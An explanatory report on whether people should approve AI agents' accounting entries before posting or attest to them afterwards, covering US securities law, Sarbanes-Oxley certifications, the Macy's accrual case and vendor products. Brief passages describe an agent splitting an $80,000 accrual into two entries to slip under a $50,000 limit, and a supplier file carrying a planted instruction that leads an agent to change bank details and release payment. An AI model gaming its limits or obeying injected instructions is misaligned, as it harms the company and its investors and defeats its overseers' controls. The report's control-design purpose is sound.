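# Human approval and after-the-fact attestation for AI agents that post accounting entries and prepare financial disclosures

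## How entries and disclosures are made, and where an AI agent comes in

A journal entry records a transaction or an adjustment in a company's accounts as equal debits and credits. Posting puts the entry into the general ledger, the master record from which accountants prepare the financial statements. People once did this work by hand, and later with software that followed fixed rules. In the past two years or so, software makers have begun to sell AI agents for it. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out several steps towards a goal and can act in other software, such as an accounting system.

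AI agents now prepare journal entries, compare one set of records with another and draft parts of listed companies' published reports. Named officers remain answerable for the results, so a company has to decide when a person reviews an agent's work. Under approval before posting, an authorised person must accept an agent's entry before it reaches the ledger. Under attestation after posting, the agent posts within set limits, and a named person later reviews the results and signs for them.

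### One accrual, from purchase order to published accounts

Suppose a listed US manufacturer, whose financial year ends on 31 December, pays a contractor $30,000 a month to maintain its machines. The purchasing department issues a purchase order, which records what the company has agreed to buy and at what price. Each month the plant manager confirms in the accounting system that the contractor did the work, and the contractor's invoice arrives some weeks later. A clerk or a program compares the order, the confirmation and the invoice (a three-way match), and if they agree, the system records an expense and a debt to the contractor.

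The invoice for December's work will not arrive until 20 January. The company wants its December figures finished by then, and the cost belongs in December. The plant manager also mentions in an email that the contractor made an emergency repair one weekend. The two sides have not agreed on a price, but she guesses $8,000. An accountant therefore prepares an accrual, which is an entry for a cost the company has incurred but has no invoice for. The entry debits maintenance expense and credits accrued liabilities by $38,000 each. Kortix's *Accounting*, a software vendor's template, lists open purchase orders with confirmed receipts and contracts with unbilled services among the usual places to look for such costs.

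The accountant may not approve her own entry, because segregation of duties bars any one person or system from both making and approving the same transaction. The controller, who runs the accounting department, checks the purchase order and the email and approves the entry, which then posts. Management can also give a general authorisation, which is standing permission for a class of transactions, such as all monthly accruals that equal the price on a purchase order. A specific authorisation covers a single transaction, such as the entry based on a guess about the weekend repair.

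The next step is the close, when staff complete and check the accounts at the end of a month, quarter or year. Someone reconciles the accrued liabilities account by comparing its balance with an independent list of what the company owes, and someone else asks why maintenance cost more in December than in November. Head office combines the ledgers of all the subsidiaries, the $38,000 becomes part of much larger lines in the financial statements, and the statements go into the annual report. The figures are accompanied by written disclosures: notes on accounting policies and legal disputes, and management's commentary on the year. Staff draft these partly from the ledger and partly from contracts, lawyers' letters and conversations, so a disclosure can be wrong even if every entry is right.

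The January invoice is for $36,500. The accountant reverses the accrual and records the invoice, which lowers January's expense by the $1,500 difference. A misstatement is material if its size or nature would matter to a reasonable investor, and $1,500 is far too small. The same error on 4,000 contracts would total $6 million, which might be material.

The approvals and comparisons along the way are part of the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes meant to give reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. The controller's approval is a preventive control because it can stop an error before anyone records it, while the reconciliation is a detective control, which finds an error afterwards. The controller operates the approval and is therefore its control owner. A risk owner, perhaps the chief accounting officer, is accountable for the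 risk of misstated expenses and may accept some of it. A material weakness is a deficiency in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that nobody will prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign a certification about the report and its controls, and they face personal liability if it is false.

### Which entries need judgement

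No one reviews most entries individually. When the manufacturer ships an order, its sales system generates the entry, and purchases and payments work the same way. People use judgement when they set up the system, to decide which account to use and when to record the entry, but not for each entry after that. Recurring entries repeat each period on a schedule. Some, such as rent, need no judgement, but the allowance for customers who will not pay needs it every time. A person writes manual entries, often for one-off events such as a write-down of a factory, the purchase of another company or the weekend repair. These usually need judgement, as do many top-side entries, which are late adjustments that head office makes for the company as a whole. Some top-side entries merely cancel out sales between subsidiaries. Others move amounts from one line of the accounts to another, or correct something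 discovered after the subsidiaries had closed their books.

Companies do not control all of these entries equally closely. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, treats entries for monthly sales, purchases and payments, and for recurring estimates, as generally subject to a company's internal controls. Nonrecurring entries may get less control, and consolidating adjustments and reclassifications generally do not appear in formal journal entries. Fraudulent entries are common at the end of a period, so auditors ordinarily concentrate their tests there. Judgement, weak control and the temptation to commit fraud therefore tend to coincide in the few days at the end of a period.

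System-generated entries can still be unsafe. In the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), the Board's staff remind auditors that managers can override controls over automated entries as well as manual ones. Agents further blur the distinction between the two. An agent's entry is system-generated, like one for a routine sale, but it may contain the kind of guess that a company used to need a person to make.

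### How an agent differs from a rule or a software robot

Accounting departments have long used fixed rules to automate simple entries. For example, a rule might accrue the monthly price on the purchase order if the plant confirms the work and no invoice has arrived by the third working day. A software robot does similar work through the screens a person would use, copying a figure from one program into another. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is the private body whose framework most US public companies use to judge their internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes these older tools from newer systems such as AI agents. A robot may contain if-then logic, but it does not learn, adapt or produce outcomes beyond its explicit programming. Agents plan, carry out and adapt multi-step tasks, often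 with outside tools and data.

For the maintenance contract, the rule accrues $30,000 and leaves out the weekend repair, because the repair is recorded only in an email. An agent can read the email, propose an accrual of $38,000 and draft the explanation.

The drawback is that an agent may answer differently on a second run. Its model produces text by choosing among likely continuations, so the same email might yield $8,000 once and nothing the next time, if the second run treats the disputed price as too uncertain to record. An agent's behaviour can also change from month to month. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus, points out that behaviour depends on the model, prompts, configuration, tools and data, several of which may change without a managed release. The paper calls an untracked edit to a prompt "an unauthorized program change".

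Uniqus' answer is to split the work. In the monthly accrual it describes, the agent reads service agreements, purchase orders, receiving data and earlier entries, identifies what the company owes and drafts the support. Conventional routines calculate the amounts and reconcile the list of items, which means that a good deal of a well-designed accounting agent is ordinary software. Cases outside approved criteria go to reviewers.

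Agents can also work across more systems. With the right permissions, one can look up a contract in one system, write to the supplier through another and post an entry in a third. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) contrasts a single agent that performs a three-way match with a workflow that uses several agents. In that workflow, an orchestrating agent delegates the match, the research into discrepancies and the correspondence with the supplier to specialised agents, then routes the result for final approval. KPMG warns that such a workflow can combine duties that the company used to keep separate, and where the agents share a model, one flaw can affect all of them.

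COSO illustrates the danger with an accounting team that used generative AI to accrue expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model did not detect the change and did not propose the monthly accrual. The team caught the omission in its month-end variance analysis, which compares actual with expected figures, but the close took longer and the team had to make an adjustment the following month. Approval before posting would probably not have helped, because an approver reviews proposed entries and there was none to review. The team's remedies included alerts for changed billing patterns and a controller's review of the accrual logic at each close. COSO does not name the company, and one case does not show how often this happens.

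The material the approver reviews also affects whether the company is relying on AI. COSO uses the term "AI reliance" when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. If the controller approves the $38,000 based only on the agent's summary, the company is relying on the agent, and COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version and to keep enough evidence to support the control. The company is not relying on the agent in this sense if the controller opens the contract and the email, works out the accrual himself and records that he did so, even though an agent wrote the first draft.

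### What the products do in late 2026

SAP, the German business software company, offers the clearest example of human sign-off before posting. In its release highlights for the last quarter of 2025, SAP (2026) listed an Accounting Accruals Agent among its new finance agents. The product page, *Automate journal entry preparation for manual accruals*, describes an agent that analyses historical data and accounting policy documents, calculates amounts and gives accountants a list of pre-filled entries "for review and confirmation". SAP also advertises that teams can post accruals twice as fast, which is a sales claim, not a measurement.

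It is unclear when buyers can deploy the Accounting Accruals Agent. SAP's product page offers it for the public-cloud edition of S/4HANA, the company's main accounting system, with an option to activate it. But the trade publication SAPinsider reported in mid-2026 that SAP community materials listed the agent for the first quarter of 2027. The two sources may refer to different editions or releases. SAP planned to release a separate agent, which coordinates the financial close, on 30 September 2026, also for the public cloud. SAPinsider advises buyers not to treat roadmap dates or product pages as proof of what they can deploy. ERP Today's *SAP’s Autonomous Finance Push Turns CFO Attention to Governance* adds that finance chiefs may have to evaluate agents that execute work before SAP's full governance layer is available.

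Other makers advertise a larger role for the software. Digits launched Agentic Close in June 2026. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Digits Unveils Agentic Close for Accounting Firms* that it handles the whole close continuously, booking and reconciling transactions as they arrive, reviewing the results and producing reports. A firm that buys it still has to decide what its own accountants sign, and when. Trintech, which sells software for the close, announced three agents in September. O'Bannon (2026), in *Trintech Launches Three New AI Agents to Advance Governed Autonomous Finance*, described them as a move from AI that offers insights to AI that does the work.

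Braintree, a consultancy that works with Microsoft's accounting system Business Central, says in *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026) that Microsoft's agents can automate accounts payable from end to end. It leaves finance leaders to decide where a human should check the work. *AccountAgent* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper, describes a system that generates bookkeeping vouchers automatically and places the human check late in the process, requiring confirmation for high-stakes steps such as finalising a period's close or submitting a tax return. The paper describes the system more than it tests it.

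It is hard to say how many companies let AI agents post entries. Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026) lists invoice processing, journal entry preparation, reconciliation and the drafting of management commentary among American companies' uses of generative AI, but it does not count the users. Deloitte's *COSO AI framework internal controls for generative AI* reports that 25% of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. These figures do not measure adoption and are not specific to finance departments, but they suggest that many companies would be deploying agents before settling who supervises them.

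### Three arrangements

Products and company policies differ in detail, but for ledger entries the choice comes down to three arrangements:

1. The agent drafts and a person posts. The agent proposes the $38,000 accrual with its support, and the controller accepts, changes or rejects it. Until he acts, the ledger stays as it was. This is approval before posting, the arrangement that SAP describes for its accruals agent.
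2. The agent posts within limits and passes on exceptions. Management gives a general authorisation for, say, accruals below $50,000 that equal the price on a purchase order for confirmed work. The agent posts the $30,000 and sends the weekend repair to the controller for specific authorisation. COSO's guidance includes a reconciliation agent of this kind.
3. The agent posts and a person attests later. Management's limits are wide enough to include the estimate for the repair, so the agent posts all $38,000 and nobody looks at the entry that day. Before the close ends, a named manager reviews what the agent has posted and signs for it. This is attestation after posting.

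If an agent refers only exceptions to a person, nobody has to review the entries within the limits, apart from the usual reconciliations. Attestation requires a named person to review those entries after posting and sign. A company can combine the two approaches or use different ones for different accounts. US law also uses "attestation" for the outside auditor's report on a company's controls, which the manager's internal signature does not replace. A manager who attests after an entry is posted can still correct a wrong accrual before the company reports its results.

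Both arrangements in which the agent posts entries depend on its limits, but the people accountable for those limits may not be the ones who enter them. SAPinsider notes that system integrators, the outside firms that install such software, may configure an agent's permissions and tolerances. A risk owner who has accepted a $50,000 limit therefore needs to know who entered it and who can change it.

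## What the law holds companies and their officers to

Under US law, a listed company is answerable for its books and controls, and its chief executive and chief financial officer are answerable for what they sign about them. The provisions that impose these duties don't mention AI. They come from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules under both. Congress added the main accounting provisions in 1977, after hundreds of companies had admitted to bribes and other dubious payments, often from off-the-books funds.

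### Books and controls

Section 13(b)(2)(A) of the Exchange Act requires a company to keep books, records and accounts that accurately and fairly reflect its transactions "in reasonable detail". This requirement has no materiality threshold. If an agent at the manufacturer accrued $8,000 for a weekend repair that never took place, the books would be wrong, even though the amount would be too small to matter to investors.

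Section 13(b)(2)(B) requires a system of internal accounting controls. The system must give reasonable assurance of four things:

1. Transactions go ahead in line with management's general or specific authorisation.
2. The company records them as necessary to prepare proper financial statements and keep account of its assets.
3. Nobody has access to assets without management's general or specific authorisation.
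4. Someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and deals with any differences.

Section 13(b)(7) defines "reasonable" as the level of detail and assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A prudent official would be unlikely to pay someone to recheck every $30,000 accrual that matches a purchase order, because the checking could cost more than the errors, but might well want someone to check a figure that a model took from an email. The definition doesn't require perfection. But companies can't program it into an agent as a number, and the SEC or a court would usually apply it after something had gone wrong.

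Lawyers have argued over what the controls provision covers. Mayer Brown (2017), a law firm, reads it as covering only accounting controls, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took the same view in a brief filed in the SEC's case against the software maker SolarWinds. The judge agreed and dismissed the SEC's claim that weak cybersecurity controls had violated the provision. Even this narrow reading covers an agent that posts to the ledger, but it may not cover one that only drafts management's commentary, although other rules apply to that work.

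Two provisions apply to individuals. Section 13(b)(5) bars anyone from knowingly circumventing or failing to implement a system of internal accounting controls, or knowingly falsifying the books. A finance manager who quietly raised an agent's limit to $500,000 to get entries past the controller would risk violating it. SEC Rule 13b2-1 bars anyone from falsifying the books, directly or indirectly, or causing someone else to do so. The rule omits the word "knowingly," and the SEC has long enforced it without proving intent.

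Rule 13a-15 (eCFR, *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*) requires companies to maintain ICFR and disclosure controls. Disclosure controls are the procedures for getting all the information a company must disclose to its chief executive and chief financial officer and into its reports on time. Management, with both officers taking part, must evaluate disclosure controls every quarter and ICFR every year. It must also evaluate any change during a quarter that has materially affected ICFR or is reasonably likely to. Replacing the controller's approval with an agent that posts on its own could be such a change if the accounts involved are large enough, and the company would then have to disclose it.

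### What the two officers sign

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives denied knowing that the accounts were false. Section 302 of the Act (15 U.S.C. § 7241) directed the SEC to require a signed certification with every annual and quarterly report. The SEC did so in Rule 13a-14.

Each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and the financial statements fairly present the company's position. The officers also certify that they are responsible for the controls and have designed them or had them designed under their supervision. They certify that they have evaluated the disclosure controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and about any fraud by people with a significant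 role in the controls.

The qualifier about the officer's knowledge applies only to the statements about the report's accuracy. The statements about controls describe what the officers have done. A finance chief who had never asked how the accruals agent works could truthfully certify that he knew of no error in the figures, but he would have more trouble certifying that he had supervised the design of the controls over the agent.

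Section 404 (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*) requires management to assess in each annual report whether ICFR was effective at year-end. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to report on the controls as well, though smaller companies and many newly listed ones are exempt.

Section 906 is the criminal provision. With each periodic report that contains financial statements, the two officers must certify in writing that the report fully complies with the Exchange Act's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer certifies it wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. Sections 302 and 404 have no prison terms of their own. The SEC enforces them mainly through civil penalties, cease-and-desist orders and bars on serving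 as an officer or director of a public company.

### Does a person have to approve each entry?

None of these provisions expressly requires human approval of accounting entries. The authorisation clauses in section 13(b)(2)(B), the most obvious source of such a requirement, concern carrying out transactions and gaining access to assets. The clause on recording transactions does not mention authorisation. In the maintenance example, the transaction is the emergency repair, and the accrual records it. On a literal reading, management must authorise the repair, but the accrual only has to be correct.

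Where authorisation does apply, a general one is enough. Congress almost certainly intended this, because a large company's sales and purchasing systems record far more transactions than anyone could approve individually. A general authorisation can easily cover an agent that accrues the price on a purchase order within a limit management has set. But the authorisation must come from management. If an outside system integrator entered the $50,000 limit and no manager considered it, the company would struggle to argue that the limit was management's authorisation.

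The definition of ICFR in Rule 13a-15 also leaves some room for checking after the fact. It includes procedures that give reasonable assurance of "prevention or timely detection" of the unauthorised acquisition, use or disposition of assets that could have a material effect on the financial statements. Because the phrase covers only these transactions, it does not give general permission to post entries first and check them later. An agent's payment to a supplier for work nobody had ordered could fall within it, but a wrong accrual would not, because no asset leaves the company.

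The definition of a material weakness is a better basis for letting agents post entries before a person approves them. The SEC wrote it into its rules in 2007, and it covers every kind of material misstatement and treats timely detection as equal to prevention. It doesn't define "timely" in days, but it applies to interim as well as annual statements, so finding a material error after the quarterly report has gone out is presumably too late.

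Rule 13a-15 does put people in charge of the control system, though it doesn't require one of them to look at every entry. It calls for reasonable assurance that a company receives and spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors", so an agent that makes payments needs authority that traces back to people. The rule also defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that the two top officers design or supervise and that the board, managers and other staff carry out.

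The inference therefore holds for these texts, but it is a weaker defence than it may seem, because a company that lets an agent post entries must still show that its limits and later checks together give reasonable assurance. The nearest thing to a safe harbour is the SEC's (2007) guidance for management on evaluating ICFR. A company that follows it satisfies the rule's requirement to conduct an evaluation, but its controls can still be inadequate.

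### From a weak control to a personal problem

Suppose the manufacturer lets an agent post accruals for all 4,000 of its maintenance contracts, without limits or later review. In March the software maker changes the underlying model, and the agent starts leaving out repairs that appear only in emails. The omissions total $6 million, which is material for this company.

The company may have had a material weakness from the day the agent went live, even before any error occurred, because a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement is enough. If the weakness still exists at the end of the fiscal year, SEC rules do not allow management to conclude that internal control over financial reporting is effective. If the company needs an auditor's report on its controls, the auditor's opinion will be adverse.

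If the $6 million reached published accounts, the company must correct them. If the error was material to those accounts, the company reissues them and warns investors not to rely on the old ones (a "Big R" restatement). If the error was too small to matter in any past period, but correcting all of it at once would distort the current one, the company revises the old figures the next time it publishes them (a "little r" restatement).

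Either kind of restatement can cost executives money. Under SEC Rule 10D-1 and the stock exchanges' listing rules, a company must recover any incentive pay that its executive officers received over the previous three years because the figures were wrong, whether or not the officers were at fault. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies only to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and only when a restatement results from misconduct, but it lets the SEC recover all of a year's bonuses and share-sale profits. Courts have applied it to officers who did nothing wrong.

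By then, the two officers have signed at least one certification about the report and the controls, and investigators will ask what they relied on. Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number*, argues that an officer used to rely on a chain of people who could each explain their judgement, and that an agent leaves a gap in that chain. Sampath, who manages finance projects at a large consulting firm, describes a client whose system automatically approved every payment that met its thresholds. The payment data were wrong, and the client overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others.

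This is one consultant's anecdote, and a person who approved the payments from the same data might have made the same mistake. Sampath also writes of a "reasonable basis" for certifying, a term that does not appear in section 302. Still, an officer does need evidence to support the certification, and a controller's dated approval with the documents attached is the easiest to produce. The accounting system already records it, and auditors know how to test it. Officers also have an incentive to require approval, because they bear the personal risk of a bad entry while most of the savings from skipping the approval go to the company. Approval gates can therefore spread through a finance department even though no statute requires them.

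Many companies report a material weakness and never restate their financial statements, and few cases end with a charge against an officer.

### Liability with and without knowledge

Much of an officer's exposure depends on what he or she knew. The table sets out the main provisions.

| Provision | Who answers | Is knowledge necessary? | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 13(b)(2); Rule 13a-15 | The company | No | Civil penalties and orders |
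| Rule 13b2-1 | Anyone | Not under the rule's wording | Civil penalties and orders |
| Section 13(b)(5) | Anyone | Yes | Civil penalties; prosecution if wilful |
| Section 302; Rule 13a-14 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | For statements about the report's accuracy, but not for those about designing and evaluating controls | Civil penalties; bars from office |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Yes | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
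| Rule 10D-1 | Executive officers | No | Loss of excess incentive pay |

Section 13(b)(4) rules out criminal liability for inaccurate books or weak controls unless someone acted knowingly, as section 13(b)(5) describes. An agent's accidental error can therefore lead to civil liability at most.

Officers can still face a civil case without having known about the error. The SEC can bring proceedings against a person who was a cause of a company's violation through an act or omission they knew or should have known would contribute to it, so carelessness can be enough. The SEC's 2026 cases included some with fraud charges and some without. Cleary Gottlieb (2026), a law firm, lists a January case in which the SEC charged the food company ADM and three former executives with accounting and disclosure fraud. In April the SEC settled with Key Tronic, an electronics manufacturer, over violations of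 the rules on books, records and internal controls. The SEC's order also named a senior vice president and the former finance chief, who had since become chief executive.

Shareholders who sue for fraud must also prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Advance Auto Parts' accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto Parts Investor Loses Bid to Reopen Accounting Suit* (2026) reports that the pension fund leading the case had not sufficiently alleged that executives had reason to know the figures were inaccurate. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes a ruling that a company has scienter only if a single official has it, so shareholders cannot prove it by combining what different employees knew.

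On that reasoning, an unread warning in an agent's log would add little to a fraud case, but the case against an officer who read the warning and signed anyway would be much stronger. An officer who avoids reading such warnings may still be reckless, and he still has to certify that he has evaluated the disclosure controls. A manager who attests to entries after they are posted will also inevitably learn about some of the agent's errors. Her attestation protects the company only if she then corrects them or tells someone who can.

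### Macy's hidden delivery costs

The best recent example is a case at the department-store company Macy's that did not involve AI. In November 2024 Macy's delayed its quarterly results because it had found a problem in an accrual account. According to its report for that quarter, *Form 10-Q* (2024), one employee who accounted for small-package deliveries had deliberately made wrong accruals and falsified documents to support them. The employee hid about $151 million of costs between the last quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2024.

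Macy's recorded $4.36 billion of delivery expenses over the period, according to Michigan Public's *Macy's says an employee hid as much as $154 million in expenses* (2024), so the hidden costs came to about 3.5% of that amount. They weighed much more heavily on profit, especially in 2023:

| Financial year | Costs left out | Net income as first reported | Net income as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
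| 2021 | $15 million | $1,430 million | $1,419 million |
| 2022 | $41 million | $1,177 million | $1,146 million |
| 2023 | $81 million | $105 million | $45 million |

Of the $81 million for 2023, $77 million fell in the last quarter of the financial year. Correcting it widened that quarter's loss from $71 million to $128 million.

Macy's management nevertheless judged the errors immaterial in every past period. It reasoned that they had not affected sales, cash flow, supplier payments or compliance with loan terms, and had not changed the trend in profits. That is a generous view, given that correcting the error cut 2023 net income by 57%. In management's favour, profit was unusually low that year, and $81 million was less than 1% of the company's cost of sales.

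Management reassessed its ICFR as of 3 February 2024 and concluded that the controls had not been effective. It identified a material weakness in the design of controls over manual journal entries for delivery and certain other expenses, and over the reconciliation of the related accrued liabilities. The design did not account for the possibility that an employee might circumvent the controls, and the controls relied on information that nobody had properly validated. A company can therefore decide that its actual errors were immaterial and still report a material weakness, because the weakness depends on the errors its controls could have missed.

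Macy's accounting error hurt both investors and executives. The shares fell 11% at the opening on the day the company reported its delayed results and cut its profit forecast, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Macy's shares fall after profit hit by accounting error* (2024). Macy's had also tied cash bonuses to an earnings measure that was about $81 million too high for 2023. *Macy's to claw back executive bonuses due to accounting scandal* (White and Neumann, 2025) reports that the company overpaid executives by $609,613, of which $352,093 was still outstanding on 1 April 2025. The executives had to repay the money even though, according to Fox Business' *Macy's gives update on employee who hid $151M*, the chief executive had said that the employee acted alone and not for personal gain.

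Macy's redesigned its controls over the expenses and accruals and checked that the information behind them was reliable. In its next annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), management concluded that the company had remedied the weakness by 1 February 2025, and its auditor, KPMG, gave the controls a clean opinion.

An approval gate alone might not have stopped this employee, since the approver would have been looking at falsified documents. Comparing the accruals with the delivery companies' later invoices would have had a better chance, because Macy's did pay its suppliers and the shortfall in accrued liabilities kept growing. The same is true of an agent that, with no intent to deceive, repeats a mistake every month and writes a plausible explanation each time, because the resulting error in the accounts would look much the same.

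### Enforcement and pending rule changes

The SEC gave accounting cases more prominence in 2026. In April, the chief accountant of its enforcement division confirmed that the division was hiring for a "SOX Group" that would pursue failures by auditors. *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* (Carney, 2026) reports that he expects the group to look for fundamental failures, such as an audit without the mandatory second reviewer, and not to challenge auditors' judgements.

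On 5 August the SEC took a larger step, announcing a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit within the same division. The unit handles accounting and reporting fraud and general accounting and auditing misconduct, so its work overlaps with the purpose of the April group. Its head is Timothy Zimmerman, previously deputy general counsel of the accounting firm RSM US (Jenkins, *Enforcement*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit in Enforcement Division* (2026) calls it the division's first formal specialised unit of modern times devoted solely to accounting and reporting fraud. It is less clear whether companies will face more cases. Carney notes that the SEC's staff had shrunk by 18% and that the PCAOB's budget had also been cut.

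The SEC is building up enforcement, but it has also proposed requiring fewer companies to get an auditor's report on their controls. Currently, a newly listed company that qualifies as an "emerging growth company" can go without the report for up to five years, but it loses the exemption early if its annual revenue reaches about $1.2 billion. The SEC's proposal on filer status, the size categories that determine a company's reporting duties, would give every newly listed company five years regardless of size. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit firms that would lose the work, objects in its *Audit Insider* (2026) that this is too broad. The proposal was still pending at the start of September 2026.

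A company exempt from the outside audit of its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) would still have to keep accurate books and maintain its controls, and after its first annual report management would have to assess ICFR every year. Its officers would still certify its financial reports, but without an outside auditor's opinion on whether the controls over an agent work. That might make them less cautious about what the agent may post, or more anxious to have a person's approval on file.

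A separate SEC proposal, also pending at the start of September, concerns replacing quarterly reports with semiannual ones. With fewer reports, a company would have more time to find and correct an agent's errors before publishing its figures, which would make attestation after posting easier to defend. But an undetected error could build up for six months before the officers next had to certify anything.

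## The case for human approval before posting

No statute requires a person to approve each accounting entry, but many finance departments insist on it when AI is involved. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), which draws on the firm's work with corporate controllers and chief accounting officers, reports that companies strongly emphasize keeping a person in the loop for almost every use of AI. It also reports that they still largely keep AI out of journal entry processing because they are concerned about governance and what they could show an auditor. However, FEI Daily's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, published by an association of finance executives, describes AI as already embedded in journal entry processing. Neither gives a count, and they could both be right if companies let AI draft entries but not post them.

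Few supporters of human approval want it for every action an agent takes. David Lee Kuo Chuen, a business professor in Singapore, told CPA Australia's magazine, INTHEBLACK, that an agent can recommend a journal entry but that a named human should approve actions that are material, irreversible or external-facing. *AI for ICFR*, written for the accounting firm Crowe (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), sorts uses of AI into three tiers of risk. It puts manual journal entries and fair value estimates in the highest-risk tier, where a person approves the output before anyone uses it.

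The strongest form of the position is that large or judgement-based entries should not be posted to the ledger until a named person who did not prepare them has examined the evidence and accepted them. Four main arguments support this.

### A signature needs a basis

The two officers who certify the accounts depend on other people's checks. FEI Daily describes the principle: "A person reviews. A person approves."

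COSO says companies should treat generative AI's outputs as "claims requiring validation" because the technology is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. When an agent accrues $8,000 for the manufacturer's weekend repair, the entry amounts to a claim that the repair took place in December and will cost about that much. The explanation attached to the entry does not prove the claim, because the same model wrote both. Someone has to compare the claim with evidence from outside the model, such as the plant manager's email or a quote from the contractor.

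This argument allows the comparison to happen before or after posting, since officers sign weeks after most entries post and a later review could also give them a basis. But once an accrual is posted, it looks like every other number in the ledger, and other people no longer treat it as a draft. Approval before posting also preserves a familiar control. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) compares a person's review of AI output, before the output moves on, to a manager's review of a preparer's work.

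### An agent that approves its own work

Uniqus points out that, unless the company's systems prevent it, an orchestrating agent can start, authorise and record a transaction and also hold the asset. If the agent also prepares the reconciliation and drafts the review memo, it is producing evidence about its own work.

Automating accounting entries can remove human checks gradually. BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, an accounting firm's advice to controllers, compares three ways of turning an invoice into an entry. Traditionally, one person prepares the entry and another reviews and posts it. If AI generates the entry but the preparer still checks and submits it, two people have looked at it, and BDO thinks a traditional audit approach may still work. If AI both generates and submits the entry, it replaces the preparer, leaving only the reviewer. Letting the agent post the entry would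 remove the reviewer too.

Having another agent do the second check would separate the permissions, but a second agent on the same model would be a much weaker safeguard than a second person.

Segregation of duties exists largely to prevent fraud. Although an agent can't profit from fraud itself, outsiders could trick it into helping them. Uniqus warns that a supplier's file could contain an instruction that the agent reads and acts on. If the agent can both change a supplier's bank details and release a payment, a fraudster needs to fool only the agent. If a person must approve the payment, the fraudster has to fool that person separately.

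### One flaw, thousands of entries

People make mistakes too, but their mistakes tend to differ. Suppose accountants estimate 4,000 accruals and get each one wrong by $1,500, with overstatements and understatements equally likely. Most of the errors cancel out, and the total is typically off by about $95,000, which is $1,500 times the square root of 4,000. If an agent makes the same $1,500 error in the same direction every time, the total is off by $6 million.

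In practice, errors are not fully independent, because a whole department can misunderstand the same policy. A badly written fixed rule also repeats its mistake on every entry. But unlike a fixed rule, which changes only when someone edits it, an agent may start making a new mistake after its vendor updates the model. COSO therefore calls for controls that keep small errors from becoming systemic.

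Approval helps only if the approver can see the pattern across entries. An accrual of $28,500 on a $30,000 contract looks plausible on its own, but a controller who sees that every accrual in the batch is 5% below the purchase order price has a reason to stop the batch.

### Errors that spread before anyone looks

Other people and programs start using an entry as soon as it posts. Uniqus gives the example of an accounts payable agent that matches deliveries to purchase orders. The month-end accrual may draw on whatever remains unmatched, so an error in the timing of a match can put an expense in the wrong period. Another agent might then write a fluent explanation for a rise in December costs that the error caused.

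Reversing an incorrect entry fixes the ledger, but it does not retrieve a payment already made or a report already sent to a lender. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) tells boards that once agents carry out decisions, companies can no longer rely solely on reviewing outputs afterwards.

The argument for human approval before posting is strongest for payments and for entries made in the last days of the close, when there is little time to trace an error. It is weaker for an accrual that someone reviews the next day, before anyone has used the figure.

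### KPMG's five risks

In its April 2026 paper on agent workflows, KPMG lists five risks that can arise when companies use agents in financial reporting. It does not estimate how likely they are. In the manufacturer's case, each could lead to a wrong entry:

1. **Ungoverned agents.** Staff across a company create agents, and nobody keeps a complete list of them or of who answers for each. One plant builds its own agent to accrue repairs, head office's agent accrues the same repair, and the expense is $8,000 too high.
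2. **Goal misalignment.** An agent concentrates on finishing its task, exploits loopholes and loses sight of the purpose of the accounts. Faced with an $80,000 accrual and a $50,000 limit, it posts two entries of $40,000.
3. **Cascading effects.** One agent accepts another's faulty output, because checking it is not part of its task. The matching agent records a January repair as December work, and the accruals agent then books the cost in December.
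4. **Systemic risks.** An error spreads through connected systems and becomes hard to trace. An agent assigns a supplier to the wrong expense account, and purchasing, payables and the ledger all copy the mistake. If the agents share one login, the accountants may struggle to find out which of them caused it.
5. **Segregation-of-duties conflicts.** A single workflow combines jobs that the company used to keep apart. One agent mistakes a quote for a completed repair and proposes an accrual. A second agent, running on the same model, makes the same mistake and approves it.

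Approval works better against unregistered agents than against cascading errors. If the ledger accepts agents' entries only after a person approves them, an agent that nobody has registered cannot post. Cascading errors are harder to catch because the incorrect entry agrees with the records the approver would normally check it against. To catch one, the approver has to go back to a document that no agent has altered.

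### Designing the gate

For the weekend repair, the controller should see the accounts, the amount, the period, the calculation, the plant manager's actual email and any doubts the agent raised. In *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, Fulmore (2026) advises companies to ask software vendors what record an agent leaves for a reviewer, including its inputs, its steps and the basis for each match.

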